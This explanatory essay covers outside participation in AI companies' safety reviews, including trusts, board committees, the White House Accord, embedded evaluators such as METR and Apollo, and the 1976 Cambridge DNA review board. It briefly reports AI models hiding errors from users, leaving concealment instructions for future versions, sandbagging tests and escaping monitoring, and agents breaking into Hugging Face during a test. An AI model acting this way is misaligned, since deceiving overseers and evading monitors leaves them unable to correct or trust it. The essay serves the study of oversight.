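# Outside participation in AI companies' safety reviews and its effect on public trust

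## How AI companies review safety, and who counts as a third party

After training a new model, an AI company has to decide whether to release it. Staff test the model for dangerous abilities, such as hacking computer systems or advising on biological weapons, and give the results to executives and directors, who approve the release, delay it or attach conditions. If the model later causes harm, the same company usually investigates. The public sees only the outcome, such as a product on sale, a postponed launch or a report written by the company, and not the evidence or the arguments that were rejected.

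Outside participation means including third parties in a company's safety reviews. A third party is a person or organization that neither works for the company nor answers to its management. Third parties can sit on or report to a safety review board, which examines evidence of risk and advises or decides on a model's training, internal use or release. They can also take part in an incident review, which examines what went wrong, why, and what must change. Their effect depends heavily on who they are and what the company lets them do.

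### The bodies that decide

OpenAI relies on a committee of directors to review safety. It set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). One of the four directors leading the committee was Sam Altman, the chief executive, who was therefore helping to review his own company's releases. Altman left the committee four months later, as Morris reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (2024). The chair is now Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who, according to OpenAI, works mainly on AI safety and the robustness of machine-learning systems.

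The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that builds and sells the models. Directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The OpenAI Foundation says the committee governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, including the business. The committee can halt a release under commitments that OpenAI gave the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025.

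In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an experienced evaluator, to its board and to the committee. Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he is joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but the Foundation's announcement describes him as a non-voting observer on the company's board, who can attend and see papers. He is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that evaluates advanced models, where he will recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

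Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a trust that chooses directors. According to *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's description of it, five trustees with no financial stake in the company hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove a share of the board, which grows over time to a majority. Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust reached that majority with the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trustees also advise the board and management on critical decisions, but they do not approve models. Anthropic expected them to stay out of daily business and focus on extreme, long-range risks, for instance by making sure that the company's leaders have an incentive to test future models carefully rather than race to market.

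The trust's purpose includes "the interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct," according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Those people have no part in choosing the trustees. Anthropic's board picked the first five, including Christiano. Sitting trustees now select new ones in consultation with the company, as Anthropic explained in July 2026 when Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined. One trustee, the former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, joined in January 2026 and left that August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. In October the physicist Christopher Stubbs filled one of two vacant seats, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, which relays a report by Fortune.

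The trust's power in a dispute is less certain than its board majority suggests, and Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public showed its limits. The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out; they can only replace directors, who could. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. The original design also let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the filing, concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' backgrounds support his second conclusion. The four trustees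 after Stubbs's appointment came from global health, national security, economics and physics, and none had made a career in AI safety research. Work on risk falls more directly to the board's safety and risk committee. Its two members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report.

In the autumn of 2026 the largest American developers promised to make board committees and outside checks general. On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Each company undertakes to maintain four layers of control:

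- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the internal teams and from the auditor and sees that the company fixes what they find.

The auditor's task is limited. According to the Accord text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended." An auditor could truthfully answer yes even if the company's model should never have gone on sale. The reports go to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires them to be published. The Accord also doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing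 method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company chooses who examines it and how.

The external auditor is, at least formally, a third party. A board committee is harder to classify, because management answers to its independent directors, but those directors belong to the company and share responsibility for the decisions they examine. Anthropic's trustees are further removed from the company, because they choose directors but are not directors themselves. None of these bodies reserves a seat for a member of the public.

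### Who outsiders are, and what they may do

Arguments about outside participation tend to confuse what kind of person participates with how much power that person has, although the two vary separately.

Outsiders can be specialists in the field, delegates of civil-society organisations, residents of a place that a decision affects, or citizens chosen by lot. Each group in that list generally knows less about the subject than the one before it and more closely resembles the general public. Christiano is clearly a specialist. Bernanke is harder to place. He is strictly a lay member, since he does not specialise in the field under review, but he is also a Nobel laureate whom the other trustees picked for his eminence. A company can therefore add lay members to a body without making it more representative of the public.

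Outsiders' powers range from being consulted, through observing, advising and voting, to investigating and publishing. Christiano is an observer on the company board but a full member of the Foundation's board, which is a level higher. Because the same person can have different powers within one organisation, readers learn little from an announcement that an expert has "joined" a company's oversight until they know the terms. The order of these powers is only rough. A member who can vote but must keep silent may achieve less than an investigator who can publish but not vote, because colleagues can outvote one dissenter in private and the public will never hear of it.

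Embedded evaluators are specialists who work inside a company for weeks or months with access to its systems and staff. They can investigate without having a vote. Meta's Oversight Board, by contrast, works from outside the company and rules on disputes over what Meta removes from its platforms.

In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of public involvement in city programmes by how much power they gave citizens. Her "ladder of citizen participation" ran from empty gestures at the bottom to citizen control at the top. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) describes two reviews of academic AI and software projects, one of which placed the projects on Arnstein's ladder. Both reviews found that most projects consulted people without giving them influence over the system's purpose. Critics call it participation-washing when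 an organisation invites outsiders for appearance and gives them no influence over the decision.

### Trust, trustworthiness and perceived legitimacy

Participation-washing is possible because trust, which is what people believe about an institution, differs from trustworthiness, which is whether the institution deserves that belief. If a company invites a dozen well-known critics to a day of briefings, publicises the visit and changes nothing, people who read the news may trust the company more even though it is no safer. If an outside specialist bound to secrecy finds a serious flaw in a model's safeguards and the company repairs it, the company deserves more trust but doesn't gain any, because the public doesn't know. If the specialist had been free to publish the finding, public trust might well have fallen even though the company had become more trustworthy.

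Perceived legitimacy is how fair and rightful people judge a body or decision to be, and researchers measure it with surveys. It can change independently of trust in the company. Someone may accept a decision as fair because a panel of ordinary citizens heard the evidence and had a real say, yet still think the company careless. Another person may be confident that the company's engineers are competent but object that nobody gave them the right to decide for everyone else.

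Much of the published advice on AI development blurs these distinctions. Kallina and her colleagues read 56 guidance documents that recommend involving outsiders in some form, published by 29 governments, international bodies and civil-society groups. Sixteen of the 29 organisations expected this involvement to increase public understanding and trust. One of them, the research institute Data & Society, reasons that "people trust processes they understand and influence". This is a psychological claim that evidence could support or refute. Some of the guidance aims more carefully for calibrated trust, meaning trust that rises and falls with what a system or institution deserves. By that standard, a participation scheme succeeds if it uncovers bad practice and trust falls as a result.

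The Accord has the same ambiguity. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote after signing it that the audits and reviews "should give people more confidence" in the technology. They may, but whether that confidence is justified depends on what the auditors find and what the companies do next, and under the Accord's terms, the public has no sure way to learn either.

### How often outsiders take part

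Software companies often involve their customers but rarely involve the general public. Kallina and her colleagues surveyed 130 people who build AI systems, asking most questions about one specific system that each had worked on, and then interviewed ten of them. Typical users had taken part in 58% of cases and experts in the relevant field in 23%. Only 4% of respondents had involved the general public, although 28% acknowledged that their system affected it. At least about six in seven of the systems acknowledged to affect the public were therefore built without involving it. Similarly, 11% of respondents had involved people who were affected by the system but didn't use it, although 32% acknowledged that their system affected such people.

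Whether respondents expected a system to harm or benefit a group also made no significant difference to how often that group took part. Respondents' motives help to explain this. They most often wanted to understand what stakeholders needed (58%); 14% named public trust as a reason and 11% named giving a say to the people affected, and those who chose such reasons ranked them lowest. Most outside involvement came in tests of prototypes and usability, after the system's purpose was fixed. None of the ten interviewees described working out that purpose with users or affected people, and one reported pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

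These figures describe habits across commercial AI development. The researchers recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and the respondents came from many industries. The questions were about building products, and the few companies that train the most capable models may make release decisions differently. For those companies, the best comparable evidence is their own published policies.

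A frontier safety framework sets out how a company will identify and limit catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for governance, which covers who decides and who checks, was 20%, and the researchers judged independent oversight "largely absent". Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, and it was often unclear who had the final say or a veto.

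Both of those last gaps concern internal checks that an outside reviewer would have to build on. An auditor can't test whether controls work as intended unless someone has written down what they are intended to do. The scores measure what companies have written, and a company may do more or less than that. They also predate the Accord, which would fill several of the gaps if the signatories carry it out. Companies could score much higher by using arrangements that already exist. The researchers calculated that a company would score 75% if it adopted the best governance commitment found in any framework for each criterion.

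There are four positions on which outsiders should take part in AI companies' safety reviews. The first favors expert evaluators with deep access inside the company, because only specialists can find a fault that the company has missed or played down. The second favors putting community and lay members on the review committee, because how much risk to accept, and on whose behalf, is not a technical question. Supporters of the third distrust any seat that the company can take away, and want a standing outside body with its own charter and budget. The fourth holds that the public should be represented through law, by legislatures, regulators and courts, and that a company's invitation is no substitute for any of them. Supporters of these positions also disagree about whether participation raises public trust at all, and whether it should be judged by that. They dispute how much access, independence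 and freedom to publish outsiders need in order to find and report anything. They also disagree about who could speak for a worldwide public, most of which has no vote in the countries where the companies are based.

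## The case for expert evaluators with access inside the company

Supporters of expert evaluation argue that a safety review is credible only if the reviewers have the skill and access to prove the company wrong. Suppose a company announces that its new model does not try to deceive its users. The evidence is in training records, logs of what the model did when staff used it, and the alerts that monitoring software raised or failed to raise. Few people outside the field could interpret this material even if the company published it. Only specialists who can search the records themselves can tell whether the claim is true. A seat on a committee is a poor substitute, because committee members mostly read what management has prepared for them.

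The companies accept much of this argument. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI credits outside assessors with confirming safety claims, guarding against blind spots and making risks more visible. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't simply publish its evidence because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see the confidential material on the public's behalf and publish their conclusions.

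### Why testing a finished model misses risks

Until recently, companies called in outside reviewers only after training, shortly before launch, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. The reviewers mostly worked from outside the company, giving the model questions and tasks and studying its answers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that such evaluators often have limited access, information and time, which makes their tests less rigorous. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

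More time would solve only part of the problem, because a model can do harm before its release. Companies use their most capable models internally as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own and often have access to code and computer systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, argued in January 2025 that testing before release is not an adequate way to manage AI risk. Many safety researchers believe that permanent outside observers could have prevented the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Nobody can check that belief, and some of the researchers who hold it work for organisations that would supply the observers. But the attack arose from how OpenAI ran its own experiments, which evaluators don't examine when they test a finished model.

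Evaluators who test only the finished model also learn little about how it came to behave well. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks and rewards the attempts that score highly. If the scoring software misses a hidden mistake, the model earns a reward for hiding it and becomes more likely to do so again. If the developer notices and starts to penalise this behaviour, the model may stop hiding its mistakes or learn to hide them better, and it might look equally honest in a final test either way. Training records can help evaluators tell which happened, for instance by showing which attempts earned rewards and what changed after the developer stepped in.

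Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, has proposed "training-run assessments" for this reason. Outside specialists would examine checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), the training tasks, the model's attempts, the reward signals and the developer's response to any warning signs. Apollo's main concern is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. OpenAI has already reported troubling behaviour during training. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

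Outsiders also need training data to learn whether a developer trained a model to do well on a particular test, according to John Steidley, chief of staff at Palisade Research, another AI safety group. His example is a test of whether the model resists being shut down. Passing is much weaker evidence of safety if the model was trained for the test.

Models can also recognise that they are being tested, and earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI showed that this can change how they behave. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the policy research institute IAPS, describes how a model that deliberately underperforms on a test of a dangerous skill could be released without the safeguards that skill requires. Logs of ordinary internal use are useful here because the model has less reason to suspect a test.

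Logs also help evaluators find rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in a proportion *p* of tasks, the chance that *n* independent trials all show no misbehaviour is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks would miss the problem about 90% of the time, whereas a log of a million internal tasks would contain about 100 cases. The evaluator would still have to find those cases, so it matters whether the company's monitoring software can catch them.

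Outsiders who have tested AI companies' monitoring software have found faults in it. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Among other flaws, they found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. METR had announced in March that one of its researchers found new vulnerabilities during a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic. These two exercises show that a few skilled people with internal access can find faults within weeks that the company's own staff had missed. Judging whether a model is scheming is much harder than finding holes in a monitoring system, and the exercises don't show that embedded evaluators can do it.

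### The programmes of 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay committing the company to host independent evaluators with access like that of employees. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would do likewise. Nine days later GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI policy, proposed terms for such programmes in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. It urged companies to start at once with assessments of how they monitor the agents they use internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. It also recommended that assessments run continuously, that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and that both sides agree in advance on how an evaluator can escalate a serious concern. An escalation procedure is needed because a quarterly report would come too late to stop a dangerous training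 run already under way.

Until then, the companies had given evaluators less freedom. During the summer exercise at OpenAI, staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that stayed on the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what it removed. They had not checked OpenAI's statement that it had since fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards it was using.

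METR had secured better publication terms in an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. This lets readers judge how much the redactions affect those conclusions. The summer summary of OpenAI's monitoring did not include such an assurance.

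Publication terms were also a central dispute in the autumn negotiations. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared findings would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open, according to a later Reuters report carried in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR published its own proposal on 14 October, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

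Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The company can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what the company removed.

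The two news reports describe different restrictions on customer data, legally privileged material and the details of model architecture, meaning how Anthropic builds its models. NDTV reports that the evaluators can't see this information at all, while UA.News reports that Anthropic can have it removed from what they publish. The difference is important for architecture because evaluators who have seen a design can take it into account even if they can't describe it in their report.

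METR is so far the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access:

- In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- In the middle tier, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
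- The highest tier adds access like an employee's, with publication rights similar to those of the middle tier.

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. The term "independent evaluator" therefore covers organisations that differ widely in how freely they can speak. If SecureBio published nothing about a chapter, readers couldn't tell whether it had found no problem or lacked permission to publish.

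Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently inside the largest banks. Both kinds of reviewer work among the staff and read internal records over a long period, but their authority is much less similar. A bank can't dismiss its inspectors, who work for the state and can call on its legal powers, whereas METR works at Anthropic because the company agreed to it.

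OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes most of the terms and approves of the choice of partners. Apollo will study whether models secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can choose what to investigate within that run, subject to the agreed access. OpenAI and METR have also reached a preliminary agreement on another test of the monitoring system.

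The other two organisations have tasks closer to quality control. Transluce, a research group, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. It may well make models safer, but specialists who mainly help the developer give the public less of an independent check than those who mainly test the developer's claims.

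### Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, step by step

Apollo has described its terms in unusual detail, so its agreement is the best guide to what an embedded evaluator can find and report. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study subversion, in which a model covertly acts against its developers' intentions, for example by weakening the controls on itself or on later models. OpenAI and Apollo have agreed on four claims to test:

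1. Training did not give models an incentive to engage in subversion.
2. Models do not engage in it even under strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

The claims depend on one another. If Apollo finds no attempts at subversion in the records of internal use, that could mean there were none or that the monitors missed them. Apollo can rely on clean records only if it shows that subversive reasoning would be detectable. Likewise, good behaviour under testing is weak evidence if the model detected the test, but it becomes stronger if the training records show that nothing rewarded bad behaviour.

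Apollo will receive relevant code, training data and the results of training runs, including rewards and any available traces of the model's reasoning. It can also query checkpoints with its own questions. This is far more access than outside testers normally get, but it covers only the agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI can withhold information if providing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has promised not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

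Interviews follow stricter rules. Apollo can speak to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, and it can suggest others. If an unauthorised employee approaches Apollo, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless it can confirm the information independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose this and explain how it limits the conclusions.

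At the end, Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on tests, internal use and detectability. Each will explain Apollo's methods, its conclusions and the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence that supports a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how redactions affect its conclusions and their own ability to judge them. TecnoAndroid reports that Apollo considers the right to describe the conditions and limits of its work essential to the agreement.

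Suppose an engineer believes that managers ignored a warning about signs of subversion during a training run. If the engineer is on the approved list, these rules let Apollo hear the story and search the training records for support. If Apollo finds the warning, it can report it, though OpenAI may ask it to remove the underlying data. If the warning was only spoken, Apollo must ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refuses, the published report would note the refusal and omit the engineer's account. An engineer who is not on the list would have to accept that OpenAI will know about the conversation before it properly begins, and might decide to say nothing.

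If Apollo finds that OpenAI's evidence doesn't support one of the four claims, readers of the final reports can take that finding seriously, because OpenAI can't suppress a conclusion for being unwelcome. If Apollo supports a claim, readers know that six specialists searched internal records and found no good reason to reject it for the models and period covered. The list of unanswered questions would show where the search stopped.

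The reader could not conclude that OpenAI's models are safe in general, because the agreement leaves out later models and other dangers, such as misuse by criminals. The reader also could not tell whether a document that OpenAI withheld to protect intellectual property would have changed the result, since only OpenAI knows what it contains. Where redactions remove the supporting evidence, the reader has to rely on Apollo's judgment instead of checking its reasoning. A lack of staff complaints would also prove little, since the staff most likely to complain may not have been on the list.

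### Objections to the terms, and the replies

Critics of OpenAI's programme compare it with Altman's pledge of "employee-like access". Mowshowitz concludes that the November agreements don't provide it. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, which requires much less, and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replies that assessors have "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Both descriptions can be true, because Apollo can see material that most outsiders never will but can't move around the company as an employee would. OpenAI calls this a first phase and says it expects to deepen the relationships. The fairest test will be whether the next agreements remove any of the present limits.

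Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says none of the assessors can read OpenAI's Slack, the messaging system where employees discuss their work. Employees choose what to write in official documents for others to read, but their messages often show who had doubts and when. Without those messages, an evaluator may never learn which documents to ask for. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it wants to help establish them. The lack of standards explains why the terms of access are provisional, but not why they exclude internal chat.

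Companies have reason to worry that evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals, and an organisation that works with several competing developers is an obvious target for thieves. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. These risks are a reason to give evaluators company laptops and supervised offices, which let them read messages without taking them away. For the same reason, GovAI lists stronger security as an advantage of embedding evaluators.

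Letting the company approve which employees evaluators can contact is harder to defend. Von Arx values interviews because employees "tell you what you're missing", and evaluators can't request information they don't know exists. She also says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to speak to employees. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Both measures help an evaluator who already knows whom to ask and has heard something worth confirming, but they don't help an employee who would speak only in confidence. METR's proposal for private interviews would address that problem directly, and Anthropic's instruction to its staff to treat evaluators as colleagues partly addresses it.

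Other critics doubt that six people are enough, even with the best terms. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that large banks get whole teams of inspectors, rotating staff and procedures refined over decades. He expects METR's team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents while other areas go unreviewed. John Strand, who owns another security firm, welcomes the same agreement as the kind of oversight people have been asking for. Krell's objection is a strong reason to doubt any general verdict on Anthropic, but a weaker reason to doubt a finding of fault, because one serious flaw is worth reporting however many others the team missed. The same holds for Apollo, since a small team can show that a safety claim is false but has to search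 far more before its approval means much.

### Who pays and chooses the evaluators

Evaluators that depend on a company's money have a reason to please it. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Among the embedded evaluators, METR has the clearest public evidence of other income. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, enough to fund an ambitious programme of evaluations and incident investigations. An organisation with that much money can risk losing any one company's goodwill more easily than a small consultancy can.

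Companies can withdraw access as well as money. METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which companies measure and charge for a model's use. METR can't study unreleased models without such access, so it depends on the companies for its work even if it never accepts a fee. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report risks not being invited back.

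Individual evaluators can also have conflicts of interest. Apollo Research bars staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, but this rule can't address the organisation's own wish to be invited back. For-profit evaluators may face a further temptation, because an acquisition could quickly make them part of a company they evaluate. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz relays, and Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz takes the refusal as a sign of good motives.

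The field is so small that people's careers overlap even without any such purchase. METR began as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Christiano, now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. This doesn't suggest that METR goes easy on OpenAI. But so few people have the necessary skills that a strict rule against all past connections would exclude many of the best evaluators. Under a looser rule, the public would have to take evaluators' independence on trust.

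The best evidence that evaluators can resist these pressures is what they have published. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's argument about the danger of AI systems that automate research, from the company's February 2026 risk report. METR wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

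Anthropic gave METR more access that October, so open criticism did not end the relationship. But one case can't show what would happen after a finding that threatened a product launch, and METR had faulted the company's argument without showing that the model was dangerous. The review applied only to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Anthropic had already developed a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which supports GovAI's case for continuous assessment.

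The companies also choose their own evaluators, which experts quoted by Reuters see as a threat to independence. A company could in theory pick a lenient evaluator or drop a strict one, and the public might never learn why. In practice, the critics of OpenAI's terms mostly respect the evaluators it has chosen. The shortage of qualified people also limits manipulation, since a company that rejected METR and Apollo would have few credible alternatives. This protection will weaken as more evaluators enter the market, unless someone other than the companies decides who qualifies.

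### Verifying a claim and accepting a risk

Better terms could answer most of these objections. Companies could give evaluators access to their chat systems, permit private interviews, host larger teams and let someone else choose the evaluator. The remaining objection is that skill at finding facts doesn't entitle anyone to decide which risks other people should bear.

If Apollo established that OpenAI's monitors would catch 99 of every 100 attempts at subversion, the finding would be valuable, and a specialist could defend it against any challenge. But whether one missed attempt in 100 is acceptable depends on what the model can do, what benefits it offers and who would suffer if it escaped control. Specialists can estimate some of these factors, but they have no special authority on how to weigh a medical discovery against a small chance of catastrophe, or on whether a company may expose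 people to a risk they never agreed to.

Choosing which claims to test also involves judgments of this kind, before any measurement begins. OpenAI's first phase concentrates on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Those are reasonable priorities, and METR has some freedom to set its own within the run it is examining. But the priorities came from the company and a small group of specialists with similar training and fears. People more worried about fraud, surveillance or lost jobs would have chosen different priorities, but they had no opportunity to propose them.

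Supporters of expert evaluation can reply that they never claimed a right to decide what risk is acceptable. Any committee, regulator or assembly that weighs the risks will need accurate facts, and it can't get them from the company alone. This justifies giving evaluators access, but it leaves that decision with the company's executives and directors, whom the public did not choose either.

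## The case for community and lay members on the review committee

Supporters of community and lay members argue that people whom a risk might harm should have a seat on the committee that decides whether to accept it. They also expect these members to ask practical questions that specialists skip, and to tell the public what they saw.

In 1976, a group of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reviewed genetic research at Harvard and MIT. They were the first citizen panel in the United States to investigate DNA research, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*, a report in Harvard's student newspaper.

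### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. In the mid-1970s some biologists feared that bacteria altered in this way could escape from a laboratory and cause disease. Many of them agreed in 1974 to put off the most worrying experiments. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), a history of the debate around Boston, explains that by 1975, when researchers met at Asilomar in California, the discussion had moved on to the conditions under which the work should proceed. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, issued guidelines that ranked laboratories from P1 to P4 by how strictly they contained their organisms. Professional biomedical researchers made up most of the committee that drafted the guidelines.

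When Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, it advertised a public meeting in a local newspaper's classified section. The notice did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came. Daniel Branton, who chaired Harvard's biohazards committee, asked why anyone should "talk just about Cambridge" when people came to Harvard from all over. Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the plan from a cover story in June and called hearings. He told Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room were laypeople, according to a transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976). The city council then voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to *Current Opinion*, an account by Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group that had campaigned for public participation. The council also called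 for a review board.

In a memo for the City of Cambridge (1976), James Sullivan, the city manager, explained why he had rejected the two most obvious designs for the board he had to appoint. If he appointed supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, each side would try to win over the neutral members. If he appointed only biologists, it would be hard to find ones who had not already made up their minds, because scientists disagreed about the danger. He also mentioned the problems that arise when scientists with an interest in the experiments control them. He therefore chose residents "from different walks of life".

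The committee's members included a structural engineer, a businessman who had once been mayor, a former city councillor, a public health nurse, a nun from a Catholic hospital and a member of a neighbourhood committee. An infectious disease doctor and Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University sociologist aligned with Science for the People, also served. Several members knew a good deal about medicine or city government, but none did biological research, so they were lay members in the strict sense. Sullivan had chosen them himself, and they were not a cross-section of the city.

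The board could request reports from the universities' biohazards committees, examine laboratory plans, take questions from residents and, with Sullivan's approval, hire scientific consultants. Sullivan's memo gave it no power to compel anyone to answer, but the universities had good reason to cooperate because the council had stopped the research while the board worked.

According to the local newspaper Cambridge Day (2026), the members met twice a week for four months and heard both sides as a jury would. Scheffler describes a "citizens' court" that wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". In practice the board accepted less, recommending that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with extra safeguards, including health monitoring for the researchers. It set aside the philosophical questions about genetic engineering as beyond its task, but insisted that scientists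 should not weigh the risks and benefits on their own.

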